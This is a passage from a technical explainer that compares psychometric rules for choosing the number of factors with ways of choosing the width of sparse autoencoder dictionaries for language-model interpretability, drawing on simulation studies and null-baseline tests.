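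The cutoff leaves out the latents that matter most for safety. A latent at the 0.2% limit fires on about 130 of the 65,000 tokens. A latent for nerve agents or backdoors in code would fire far less often in ordinary web text, so this test would not cover it.

The same dictionary failed when Dorrell applied it to other data. English Wikipedia caused no violations between pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One latent responds to foreign words in English text, such as "Le Monde Diplomatique". On French text it fires so widely that it is always on when a latent for words like "as" and "like" fires, which makes it that latent's parent. On English web text, the children of such foreign-word latents almost always fired without them, in one case 2,115 times out of 2,129. On Python code, a latent for stray spaces became the parent of a latent that fires on islands and beaches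 in English text and on certain indentations in code.

Changing the layer had a similar effect. Dorrell kept the text the same and applied the layer-8 dictionary to activations from other layers. Layers 7 and 9 had no violations, layer 10 had 3, layer 6 had 22, and layer 4 had 146. Most of the violations at layer 6 involved one latent. It had fired on 6% to 38% of the first 40 tokens of a passage at layer 8, and it fired on all of them at layer 6.

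These failures are consistent with the theory, because the condition describes a dictionary that is optimal for a given set of data, and training made this one close to optimal for English web text. On other data, some latents fire almost everywhere, and others fire only where those do. If training continued on French text, the penalty would separate the nested latents again through splitting or absorption.

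A violation means that the latents no longer relate to one another as they did on the text people used to label them, but it does not by itself show that the selected latents have lost coverage. The island latent is an example of how badly a label can fail. Misuse of a model often involves unusual text, such as code, other languages or deliberately odd formatting. Coverage on such text could be quite different from coverage measured on ordinary English web pages, so the labelled examples for a safety-relevant concept should include the kinds of text the intervention will have to work on.

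## How do psychometricians decide how many factors to keep?

Psychometricians have many rules for choosing the number of factors, and the rules often give different answers for the same data. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which started with 103 candidate questionnaire items, one common rule gave eight factors, another gave six, and a plot of the eigenvalues suggested two. The researchers kept two, then dropped 88 items that had weak loadings or loaded on both factors.

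A small example shows where such disagreements come from. Six variables form two blocks of three. Variables in the same block have a correlation of 0.5, and variables in different blocks have a correlation of 0.1. Two factors with a correlation of 0.2 reproduce this pattern exactly if each variable loads only on its own block's factor, with a loading of about 0.71, so the right number of factors is two. The correlation matrix has one eigenvalue of 2.3, one of 1.7 and four of 0.5.

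### Telling factors from sampling noise

Kaiser's rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above one, on the grounds that a factor should account for more variance than a single variable does. Here it keeps two. The rule makes sense for a whole population, where unrelated variables have eigenvalues of exactly one. In a sample, chance correlations push some eigenvalues up and others down. The eigenvalues still add up to the number of variables, so about half are above one, and with 20 unrelated variables Kaiser's rule would keep about ten factors.

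The rule remains popular because it is simple and many statistics programs use it by default. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* (Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper, 2021) cites a review in which 55% of studies used it. The Psychometric Society's *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis* (2016) quotes the psychologist Bill Revelle's opinion that this rule is the worst, although no rule is best.

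In Cattell's scree test, the analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and looks for an elbow, where a steep drop gives way to a nearly flat line. The analyst keeps the factors before the elbow. In the example, the drop from the second eigenvalue to the third is 1.2 and the line is flat after that, so the test keeps two factors. Real plots are often less clear. One way to find the elbow without relying on judgement is to compute the acceleration factor, which is the drop before an eigenvalue minus the drop after it, and place the elbow where this is largest. The acceleration factor is −0.6 at the second eigenvalue and 1.2 at the third, so the elbow is at the third and the analyst again keeps two factors.

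Horn's parallel analysis (1965) accounts for sampling noise. The analyst simulates many data sets of unrelated variables, with the same numbers of people and variables as the real one, and computes their eigenvalues. Starting with the largest, the analyst compares each real eigenvalue with the average random eigenvalue of the same rank, and keeps factors until a real eigenvalue fails to exceed that average. A stricter version uses the 95th percentile of the random eigenvalues instead of the average. In Horn's example, with 65 variables and 297 people, 16 eigenvalues were above one but only nine were above their random counterparts.

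A formula gives a rough idea of how large random eigenvalues get. As Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, explain, the eigenvalues of *p* unrelated variables measured on *n* people mostly lie below an upper edge of (1 + √(*p*/*n*))². For six variables, the edge depends on the sample as follows:

| People | Upper edge for random data | Eigenvalues above the edge |
|---|---|---|
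| 20 | 2.40 | None |
| 50 | 1.81 | 2.3 |
| 200 | 1.38 | 2.3 and 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.05 | 2.3 and 1.7 |

The correlations are the same in every row, but the number of factors kept rises from zero to two. With 20 people, chance alone could produce an eigenvalue of 2.3, so the data provide little evidence for either factor.

The edge only approximates the thresholds in parallel analysis, and it is stricter than they are with so few variables. The formula describes very large data sets, and the largest eigenvalue in small random ones is lower on average. Parallel analysis also uses a lower threshold for the second eigenvalue than for the first. It might therefore keep one or two factors even with 20 people, although the eigenvalues in a sample that small would scatter widely around 2.3 and 1.7. As the sample grows, all the random eigenvalues approach one, so parallel analysis approaches Kaiser's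 rule.

### Correlated factors with few variables

Now suppose the correlation between variables in different blocks is 0.3 instead of 0.1. Two factors still reproduce the correlations exactly, but the correlation between the factors is now 0.6. The eigenvalues become 2.9, 1.1 and four of 0.5. The first eigenvalue includes the variance that the two blocks share, which leaves little for the second.

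Several rules are now less reliable. The acceleration factor is 1.2 at the second eigenvalue and 0.6 at the third, so this rule keeps only one factor. With 200 people, the second random eigenvalue averages a little over 1.1, so parallel analysis may or may not keep the second factor.

More data cannot always help. Suppose that each factor has *J* variables with a loading of *a*, and that any two factors have a correlation of φ. From the formula that Braeken and van Assen give, the second eigenvalue in the population is

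1 + (*J* − 1)*a*² − *J*φ*a*²

However strong the loadings are, the second eigenvalue is below one whenever the correlation between the factors, φ, is greater than (*J* − 1)/*J*, where *J* is the number of variables per factor. This limit is 0.67 with three variables per factor and 0.9 with ten. Above it, Kaiser's rule misses the second factor even with data on the whole population. So does parallel analysis, because its threshold for the leading eigenvalues never falls below one by more than chance.

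The problem is that parallel analysis compares every eigenvalue with data that have no factors. Once the first factor is established, the second eigenvalue should be compared with what it would be if there were only one factor. Braeken and van Assen's empirical Kaiser criterion corrects for this by multiplying the upper edge by the average of the remaining eigenvalues. After an eigenvalue of 2.9, the other five average 0.62, so with 200 people the threshold for the second would be 0.62 × 1.38, or about 0.85. However, the criterion's minimum threshold is 1. It keeps the second factor, whose eigenvalue is 1.1, but would miss any factor with an eigenvalue below 1.

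The Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test (NEST), which Achim introduced in 2017, uses simulation instead. Like parallel analysis, it starts by simulating data with no factors. If the first real eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the first simulated ones, the analyst fits a one-factor model to the real data, simulates new data from that model, and compares the second eigenvalues in the same way. The analyst keeps adding factors until the next real eigenvalue no longer exceeds the 95th percentile of those simulated from a model with *k* factors, and then retains *k* factors.

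In the example, a one-factor model with equal loadings can reproduce only the average correlation, 0.38. It implies one eigenvalue of 2.9 and five of 0.62. A second eigenvalue of 1.1 would be very unusual in samples of 200 from that model, so NEST adds a second factor. The two-factor model fits exactly, so NEST stops. Revised parallel analysis works much the same way but estimates the model differently.

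The comparison data method also simulates data with known numbers of factors, but it uses the whole set of eigenvalues. The analyst checks whether simulated data with two factors reproduce the real data's eigenvalues significantly better than simulated data with one, then whether three factors do better than two, and stops when the improvement is no longer significant (Auerswald and Moshagen, quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *Descriptions of the Tests for the Number of Factors*).

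### Looking at the correlations that remain

Velicer's minimum average partial (MAP) test removes principal components (the directions of greatest variance) one at a time, rather than comparing eigenvalues with a threshold. After each removal, the analyst averages the squared correlations that remain between the variables. Removing shared variance should lower this average, but removing too much introduces new correlations among what is left of the variables and raises it. The analyst keeps the number of components at which the average is lowest.

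| Components removed | Average squared correlation, blocks correlated 0.1 | Average squared correlation, blocks correlated 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.106 | 0.154 |
| 1 | 0.141 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | At least 0.200 | At least 0.200 |

MAP keeps only one component when the blocks have a correlation of 0.3. At 0.1, the average is lowest after removing two components, but only by a small margin, and the result depends on the version of the test. O'Connor's version keeps two, because it keeps none only if the original average is lower than all the later ones. The version that Cosemans and colleagues describe keeps none if removing the first component raises the average, which it does here. These problems arise because each factor has so few variables. Removing both components leaves correlations of −0.5 between variables in the same block, even though two is the right number.

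Exploratory graph analysis treats the variables as a network. The link between two variables is their partial correlation, the correlation that remains after accounting for all the other variables. A penalty sets weak links to zero. An algorithm then finds clusters by following random walks through the network, since a random walk tends to stay within a cluster. The number of clusters is the number of factors to keep.

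In the original example, the partial correlations are 0.33 within a block and 0.02 between blocks. When the blocks have a correlation of 0.3, the partial correlations are 0.30 and 0.06. Two clusters are easy to see in both cases, which helps explain why the method works well with correlated factors. Its early version worked poorly on data with a single factor, because its measure of a good division penalises having just one cluster. A later version avoids this problem by adding simulated variables to the data.

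### Comparing fitted models

Another approach is to fit models with one, two, three or more factors and see how well each reproduces the correlations. An extra factor always improves the fit, so the analyst needs a way to decide when the improvement is too small to justify adding one.

In the sequential chi-square test, the analyst starts with no factors and adds one at a time until the difference between the model and the data is no longer statistically significant. Each step tests whether the model is exactly right, so with a large enough sample, the test will reject a model that is only approximately right, and the analyst will keep adding factors.

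In the Hull method, as in the scree test, the analyst looks for an elbow, but in a plot of model fit against degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of correlations minus the number of free parameters). The analyst first discards models that fit worse than simpler ones, then chooses the remaining model that fits much better than the next simpler one and only slightly worse than the next more complex one.

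The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, after subtracting the misfit that sampling error would cause. One rule keeps the smallest number of factors with an RMSEA below 0.05. A more lenient rule requires only the lower end of the RMSEA's 90% confidence interval to be below 0.05. *A Comparison of Methods for Determining the Number of Factors to Retain* (2025) describes a third rule, which adds a factor only if doing so lowers the RMSEA by at least 0.015.

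Information criteria charge a price for every free parameter. If *L* is the likelihood of the data under the model, *q* the number of parameters and *N* the number of people, the two best-known criteria are

AIC = −2 ln *L* + 2*q*

BIC = −2 ln *L* + *q* ln *N*

and the analyst picks the model with the lowest value. BIC charges more than AIC in any sample of at least eight people.

AIC and BIC can penalize extra factors very differently in practice. In *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013) fitted models to 212 Colorado high school students' answers to 30 questions about their values. Going from three factors to four adds 27 free parameters and lowers −2 ln *L* by about 96. The AIC penalty for those parameters is 54, which is smaller than the improvement in fit, so AIC is lower with four factors. The BIC penalty is about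 145, so BIC is lower with three.

An analyst can also test a model's predictions directly by estimating it on some of the people and checking it on the others. In a recent version, the analyst repeats this over several subsamples, uses each model to predict each variable from the other variables, and keeps the number of factors with the lowest average prediction error.

### How often the rules are right

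Researchers compare the rules by simulating data with a known number of factors and counting how often each rule gives that number. Caron (2025), in *A Comparison of the Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test to Other Stopping Rules*, used 24 variables and one to eight factors. The loadings ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, the correlations between factors from 0 to 0.3, and the samples from 120 to 480 people. Caron simulated 1,000 data sets for each of the 360 combinations.

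With one or two factors, parallel analysis, NEST and the empirical Kaiser criterion chose the right number of factors almost every time. The chi-square test and the Hull method did so about 80% of the time. The chi-square test tended to keep too many factors, and the Hull method too few. With six or eight factors, NEST and parallel analysis were the most accurate overall. Correlations between factors affected NEST much less than they affected parallel analysis. All five rules tended to miss factors in these harder cases, and the empirical Kaiser criterion and the Hull method did worst.

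Some of the factors were nearly impossible to find. Eight uncorrelated factors with three variables each and loadings of 0.4 have population eigenvalues of 1.32, but with 24 unrelated variables and 120 people, sampling error alone can produce eigenvalues up to about 2.09. Parallel analysis did better than NEST in the weakest eight-factor cases. Caron attributes this partly to their different thresholds, since parallel analysis used the average of the random eigenvalues and NEST uses the 95th percentile.

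Auerswald and Moshagen (2019) ranked the methods differently for correlated factors, though they did not include NEST. In the passages that O'Connor quotes, parallel analysis, the empirical Kaiser criterion and the Hull method did well with one factor or uncorrelated factors, even in small samples. With correlated factors, comparison data and the chi-square test did better, especially when each factor had few variables. Auerswald and Moshagen recommend combining the chi-square test with one of the first three methods, since the answer was almost always right when the two agreed. Disagreement meant that the factors were probably hard to detect, and in that case Auerswald and Moshagen advise using at least 500 people.

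Caron's simulated data followed the factor model exactly, and all the factors in a data set were equally strong. Real data also contain many weak influences that nobody intended to measure. Cosemans and colleagues simulated these influences by adding 200 minor factors to three major ones in data on 20 variables. They drew 1,000 samples for each of eight conditions. The major factors explained either 60% to 80% of each variable's variance (strong) or 20% to 40% (weak), and their correlations were either 0 or 0.5. The table gives the chance of keeping exactly three factors, first with 100 people and then with 1,000, as estimated by a regression model they fitted to the results.

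| Rule | Strong, uncorrelated | Strong, correlated | Weak, uncorrelated | Weak, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser's rule | 8%, 11% | 9%, 12% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Scree test (acceleration factor) | 85%, 84% | 2%, 2% | 23%, 22% | 0%, 0% |
| Parallel analysis (95th percentile) | 97%, 92% | 98%, 95% | 7%, 3% | 11%, 5% |
| Revised parallel analysis | 93%, 49% | 95%, 57% | 14%, 1% | 18%, 2% |
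| MAP | 10%, 15% | 25%, 34% | 3%, 5% | 9%, 13% |
| Exploratory graph analysis | 96%, 99% | 96%, 99% | 33%, 67% | 30%, 64% |

The scree test failed when the factors were correlated, as it did in the six-variable example. Parallel analysis did not, probably because each factor had six or seven variables instead of three. It did fail when the major factors were weak, and kept about two to three factors too many on average.

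Most surprisingly, revised parallel analysis performed much worse with more data. A larger sample makes the minor factors easier to detect, and Cosemans and colleagues count a rule as wrong if it keeps any of them. NEST tests much the same hypothesis, so it might have the same problem. Caron's simulation could not have revealed this, because it had no minor factors.

The same pattern appears in real data. In *Measuring Burnout Among University Students*, parallel analysis of a 15-item questionnaire gave eight factors in a sample of 3,879 students. The researchers considered several of these trivial and kept three, the same number as in the original version of the questionnaire.

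Researchers also disagree about how to handle answers that fall into a few categories, such as yes or no. Cosemans and colleagues found that ordinary correlations led to the right number of factors more often than tetrachoric ones, which estimate the correlation between continuous variables assumed to underlie the yes-or-no answers. But in *Neues zum Faktorenzahlproblem*, a German dissertation on the number-of-factors problem, NEST was most accurate for such data with tetrachoric correlations, provided the sample had 500 people. *A Comparison of Methods for Determining the Number of Factors to Retain* instead favours out-of-sample prediction error and a Bayesian method for categorical data.

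Because no rule is clearly best, some researchers combine several. *semanticfa* (2026), a software package that analyses the meaning of questionnaire items without response data, applies up to five criteria and reports the most common result, or the smaller number if there is a tie. Combining rules is most useful when they make different mistakes, but many of them start from the same eigenvalues. Goretzko and colleagues have instead trained machine learning models on simulated data to predict the number of factors. *Dimensionality Assessment in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, Goretzko's project page, reports that these models are consistently more accurate than common rules in simulations. However, their predictions depend on how the designers of the simulated data defined a factor.

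Goretzko's review, *How Many Factors to Retain in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2025), advises which rule to use for which kind of data and calls for more care with overly simple rules. Most of that advice comes from studies with few variables. Caron used 24, and Cosemans and colleagues used 20. *Evaluating Factor Retention in Large Factor Analysis Models* (2026), in *Educational and Psychological Measurement*, compares 15 methods on larger models, where deciding how many factors to keep is especially difficult.

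### Is there a true number of factors?

In a simulation, the correct number of factors is known because the researcher set it, but real data may not have a correct number. Personality researchers, for example, have argued for decades over how many basic traits people have. Raymond Cattell's questionnaire measures 16, Hans Eysenck's theory has three, and the Big Five model has five. Eysenck put the three numbers, "16, 5, or 3", in the title of a 1991 paper on the dispute.

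Some of these counts are compatible. Cattell's 16 factors are correlated, and a factor analysis of them gives fewer, broader factors. Two researchers can therefore agree about the correlations but disagree about how finely to divide personality. The count also depends on the choice of questions, because a trait that no question covers cannot appear as a factor.

Preacher and colleagues argue that looking for the true number of factors is a mistake. Every factor model simplifies, because the relations between questions and factors are rarely exactly linear and loadings differ from person to person. If the factor model were literally true, the number of factors would probably be far larger than the number of variables, or even infinite. Cattell held a version of this view in 1966 and advised analysts to ask how many factors are worth keeping.

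The choice depends on the analyst's purpose, and Preacher and colleagues distinguish two. An analyst who wants the approximate truth should look for a model that fits reasonably well, where removing a factor makes the fit much worse and adding one hardly improves it. An analyst who wants a model that generalises should keep the number of factors that gives the best predictions for a new sample from the same population.

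The two goals can lead to different numbers of factors because a model's error on new data has two main parts. Approximation error is the misfit that would remain even with data on the whole population. Estimation error comes from having a limited sample. Adding factors reduces approximation error but increases estimation error, because the same data have to determine more loadings. A larger sample reduces estimation error, so keeping more factors can then lower the error on new data. The approximately true number of factors does not depend on how many people answered the questionnaire.

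Preacher and colleagues tested ways of choosing the number of factors on simulated data with 9, 12 or 15 variables, one to five major factors and some minor ones, and samples of 100 to 3,000 people. The lower end of the RMSEA's confidence interval was the best guide to the number of major factors and rarely gave too many, whatever the sample size. The design partly explains this result, because the simulated populations had an RMSEA of exactly 0.05 at the right number of factors, and the rule used 0.05 as its cutoff. AIC worked well with samples of 100 people but gave far too many factors in larger samples.

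AIC looked much better when the goal was to predict new data. In samples of 100, the number of factors that predicted best was close to the number of major factors. In larger samples, the best number was higher, sometimes much higher, and AIC tracked it more closely than the other rules did. On this view, critics who fault AIC for keeping more factors as samples grow are judging it against a goal it was not designed for.

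The questionnaire about students' values shows the same conflict in real data. Its designers meant it to measure how much students value three things: academic achievement, social love and independence. Preacher and colleagues compared models with two to ten factors, then tested them on another 213 students.

| Rule | Factors chosen |
|---|---|
| BIC | 3 |
| RMSEA, lower end of the interval below 0.05 | 4 |
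| RMSEA below 0.05 | 5 |
| Best prediction for the other students | 7 |
| AIC | 8 |

Preacher and colleagues treat the lower end of the RMSEA interval as support for three factors, though with three factors it was 0.051, just above their cutoff. Seven factors predicted the other students' answers best, but the extra factors become hard to interpret, and they conclude that three is approximately right.

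When the goals conflict, they suggest choosing the model that generalises better, as long as it fits acceptably and people can interpret its factors. That condition becomes more important as samples grow. They note that with an extremely large sample, the saturated model predicts new data best, but it reproduces all the correlations and has no factor structure.

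## Can a factor retention rule set the width of a sparse dictionary?

No psychometric retention rule can set the width of an SAE as it stands. The rules cannot return more units than the activation has dimensions, and most are designed to guard against sampling noise, which almost disappears with several hundred million tokens. Some of the ideas behind them, such as comparing a result with a random baseline or penalizing complexity, apply more generally. Researchers have tried several of these ideas on SAEs, but none yet gives a width at which the dictionary reliably covers a chosen concept.

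### More latents than dimensions

Kaiser's rule, the scree test, parallel analysis and NEST all count eigenvalues, so they can't retain more factors than an activation has dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, that limit is 2,304. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with 73,728 latents for this model, 32 times the limit.

The other rules have a similar limit. After an analyst removes 2,304 principal components for the MAP test, nothing remains to correlate. Exploratory graph analysis sorts the variables into clusters, so it cannot find more clusters than variables. The chi-square test, the Hull method, RMSEA, AIC and BIC all compare fitted factor models, and a model with 2,237 factors has more free parameters than there are variances and correlations to fit.

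Raising the limit would not help, because correlations contain very little information about how many overlapping features there are. If three independent, equally variable features lie in a plane with their directions 120 degrees apart, the two coordinates are uncorrelated, so both eigenvalues are exactly one. Six features 60 degrees apart give the same two eigenvalues, and so does noise that is equally strong in every direction. Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis would find no factors in any of these cases. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, as in the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, the eigenvalues should lie between about 0.7 and 1.4, and Kaiser's rule would keep roughly 50 factors.

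An SAE can find more directions because it uses information that the correlations do not contain. Only a few features are active on any one token, so each activation is close to a combination of a few directions. Over many tokens, those directions can become identifiable.

Eigenvalue methods make more sense for an autoencoder that compresses its input. *Training-Free Bottleneck Width Planning for Convolutional Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for choosing the width of a network's narrowest layer from the spectrum of a set of images, before training. That layer has fewer units than the image has pixels, so it doesn't matter that an eigenvalue method can't return more factors than the input has dimensions.

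### Almost no sampling noise

With 2,304 dimensions and 500 million tokens, the upper edge for random eigenvalues, (1 + √(*p*/*n*))², is 1.004. Even if neighbouring tokens were so alike that the sample was equivalent to only 5 million independent tokens, the edge would be 1.04. Parallel analysis therefore gives practically the same answer as Kaiser's rule.

Rules that test for remaining structure have the opposite problem, because they can detect almost anything in a sample this large. Revised parallel analysis already became less accurate when Cosemans and colleagues increased the sample from 100 people to 1,000, because it picked up minor factors. BIC is the strictest of the usual information criteria, but it would hardly limit the number of factors here. An extra factor adds at most 2,304 loadings, and the penalty per loading is ln(500,000,000), or about 20. The total penalty is about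 46,000, or less than 0.0001 per token, so an extra factor would lower BIC even if it improved the fit only slightly.

Noise can still affect a single rare latent. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens occurs only 500 times in 500 million, which is the sample size of an ordinary questionnaire study. But a rule based on correlations across all tokens cannot show whether those 500 examples were enough.

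### No elbow in the error

An analyst could ignore the eigenvalues and look for an elbow in the SAE's own reconstruction error. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) gives errors for TopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Latents | Squared error, L0 of 20 | Squared error, L0 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 3.11 | 2.50 |
| 16,384 | 2.63 | 2.08 |
| 65,536 | 2.35 | 1.82 |

The first fourfold increase in width cuts the error by 15% to 17%, and the second by 11% to 13%. The gains are shrinking, but the error has not levelled off. Replacing the activation with the reconstruction also does less damage to the language model's predictions as width increases. If width is plotted on a linear scale, the curve looks much flatter over the second step than the first because the second adds four times as many latents, but this bend almost vanishes on a logarithmic scale.

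A plot of SAE loss against dictionary width may have no elbow. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, note that the loss tends to follow a power law in the number of latents. Under a power law, every doubling of the width reduces the loss by the same percentage, so no width stands out. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) varies the sparsity penalty instead of the width and similarly reports no bump or knee in the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy, which it takes as some evidence that no single sparse decomposition is the correct one.

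The share of dead latents depends on the dictionary's design, which limits its use as a stopping signal. In the same comparison on Gemma 2 2B, 90% of latents were alive in the widest TopK dictionary with an L0 of 20, compared with 22% in a JumpReLU dictionary, which gives each latent its own threshold. The number of live JumpReLU latents rose from about 2,500 to 14,400 while the nominal width rose 16-fold.

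In practice, people who compare widths use judgement to weigh several such signs. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of models that segment medical images, tests dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activation. It recommends 16, because the narrowest dictionary had broad, vague latents and the widest had many dead and fragmented ones. Others fix the width and tune something else. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses four latents per activation dimension and a sparsity penalty that leaves about 50 latents active.

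### The width at which extra latents stop helping

In theory, the loss cannot fall further beyond a certain width. Dorrell derives this for a dictionary with unit-length directions, an ideal encoder and the loss ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + 2λ‖*z*‖₁. If two latents fire on a datapoint, a single new latent that points along their combined contribution can reconstruct it equally well with less total activation. With unlimited width, training can therefore reach an optimum by giving every datapoint its own latent.

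Sometimes far fewer latents are enough. The decoder's constant vector *c* is a starting point, and datapoints on the same ray from it can share a latent. When λ is close to zero, the best starting point is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. Dorrell tested this with 30 latents on two-dimensional, cross-shaped data. The median lies at the centre, and only four latents ever fired, one for each arm. One-dimensional data need at most two latents, one in each direction.

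The penalty λ determines when to stop. Suppose the dictionary leaves an error of length *r* on some token, and someone adds a latent that points along that error and has a small value *s* on that token. The loss changes by

(*r* − *s*)² − *r*² + 2λ*s* = *s*² − 2(*r* − λ)*s*

For small enough *s*, this is negative exactly when *r* is greater than λ. Adding a latent can therefore lower the loss if at least one token has an error longer than λ. Dorrell proves that if a locally optimal dictionary leaves no token with an error that long, no wider dictionary can achieve a lower loss.

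Real dictionaries seem to be far from meeting the stopping condition. For the GPT-2 dictionary with 24,576 latents, Dorrell estimates λ at about 2.3 for a typical token, which is 3% of that token's distance from the average activation. The dictionary leaves 14% of the variance unexplained, so its typical error is about 37% of that distance, or 12 times λ. To meet the condition, the unexplained share would have to fall below about 0.1% on every token. Real activations rarely lie on the same ray, so reaching that level would probably take almost as many latents as there are tokens.

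This stopping rule looks like a retention rule, but a person sets its threshold by choosing λ, whereas in parallel analysis the threshold follows from the sample size and the number of variables. A smaller λ calls for a wider dictionary. The rule also leads to a dictionary that would be useless for interventions, since a latent that stands for one token in the training data does not represent a concept.

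### Latents that pile up on common features

Long before that limit, extra latents could go to the wrong places. Michaud and colleagues treat training as a problem of dividing *N* latents among features. If feature *i* occurs on a share *p*ᵢ of tokens and receives *n*ᵢ latents, the total loss is

*p*₁*L*(*n*₁) + *p*₂*L*(*n*₂) + …

where *L*(*n*) is the loss that remains on a feature with *n* latents. They assume that frequency falls with rank as *i*^−(1+α), so a larger α means that rare features are rarer.

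If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, a second latent for the same feature has no benefit. The *N* latents then represent the *N* most common features, and widening the dictionary steadily adds rarer ones.

Features with several dimensions, such as the circle for days of the week, can change this. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from an artificial circle and found that dozens of latents could divide it into ever shorter arcs, each lowering the loss slightly. Suppose the loss on such a feature falls as *n*^−β, where *n* is the number of latents it has. If β is greater than α, the number of features with at least one latent still grows in proportion to *N*. If β is smaller, that number grows only as *N* to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α), and most new latents go to features that already have many. With β = 0.05 and α = 0.34, a dictionary ten times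 as wide would have latents for about six times as many features.

In a simulation where only the most common feature had this kind of loss curve, a dictionary with 100 million latents found just 3 million features. The loss still fell smoothly, so an analyst watching it would see nothing wrong. A larger dictionary could therefore split a common feature into finer pieces and still have no latent for a rare safety-relevant concept.

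Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens in real SAEs, because nobody knows the true values of α and β. They sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they fire and measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on logarithmic axes. They took these slopes to mean that α is roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but in their own model the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative. Absorption and splitting also distort these frequencies. They also estimated α from the rate at which language models improve with size and got values between 0.07 and 0.34, but they call this estimate highly speculative.

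The evidence on β is somewhat reassuring. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the spheres with more dimensions could absorb at least 10,000 latents. But when the feature's strength also varied, as it probably does in real models, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this plateau the strongest argument against a pile-up. They also looked for crowded latents in Gemma Scope and found few with nearly identical directions. In one dictionary where they checked such latents, the near-duplicate of each was dead.

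### Comparing a dictionary with a random one

The comparison with a null, a case with no real structure to find, does carry over from parallel analysis. A large dictionary can score well on many tests by chance, so its scores mean little without such a baseline.

Korznikov and colleagues first used their artificial data, which had 3,200 known features, to test whether good scores imply that an SAE has found the true features. Each activation combined about 20 features, and each SAE had the correct width and a target L0 of 20. When all features were equally frequent, only one of the four SAE designs, TopK, succeeded.

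In a more realistic version, the frequencies ranged from about one activation in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%. A feature counted as recovered if a latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. A perfect retention rule would not have helped, because the width and L0 were already correct. The features in this test were independent, but the same designs also did poorly on SynthSAEBench, which has correlated features. One design there explained 84% of the variance with an average best similarity of 0.375.

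Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues built three nulls by restricting what an SAE can learn:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent keeps a random direction, and training adjusts only when and how strongly it fires.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

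They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, using two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B. The table gives average scores over three runs for one design, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 160. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probes. In the editing test, an intervention must change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

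| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe 200 latents from each dictionary and then use the descriptions to predict which passages would activate them. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained dictionary and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, prediction accuracy was above 70% for about 30% of latents.

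They conclude that these tests cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. That seems right, although saying the baselines "match" the fully trained dictionaries is a little strong. The fully trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on the one-latent probe and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs each, some real differences probably went undetected.

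The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within a similarity of 0.8 of any random starting direction. But a latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces this to about 0.3, and the results under that limit are more striking. The variance explained fell to 0.69, but the one-latent probe still scored 0.64 and editing 0.68.

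These nulls cannot be used to choose a width. Parallel analysis ranks factors by size and compares each with its own random counterpart, so the analyst can stop at the first factor that is no larger than its counterpart. Korznikov and colleagues instead compared whole dictionaries, all 32 times as wide as the activation vector. Their comparison shows whether training did better than chance on a given test, but not whether adding another 10,000 latents would be worthwhile.

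Running the nulls at several widths would still be useful. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The best latent in a wider dictionary may therefore score higher even if the dictionary has learned nothing more, and detecting this requires a null of the same width. *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) includes null tests for every model and dictionary size, but as a quality check rather than a way to choose a size.

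### Charging for description length

A criterion that does give a definite width comes from information theory. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a model's activations to a friend in two parts: the latent values for every token, and the decoder that turns them back into activations. The decoder goes only once, so with a large dataset the latent values make up almost all of the message. For each token, the message has to specify which latents are active and what values they have. With *D* latents in the dictionary and *B* bits for each value, this takes at most about

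L0 × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

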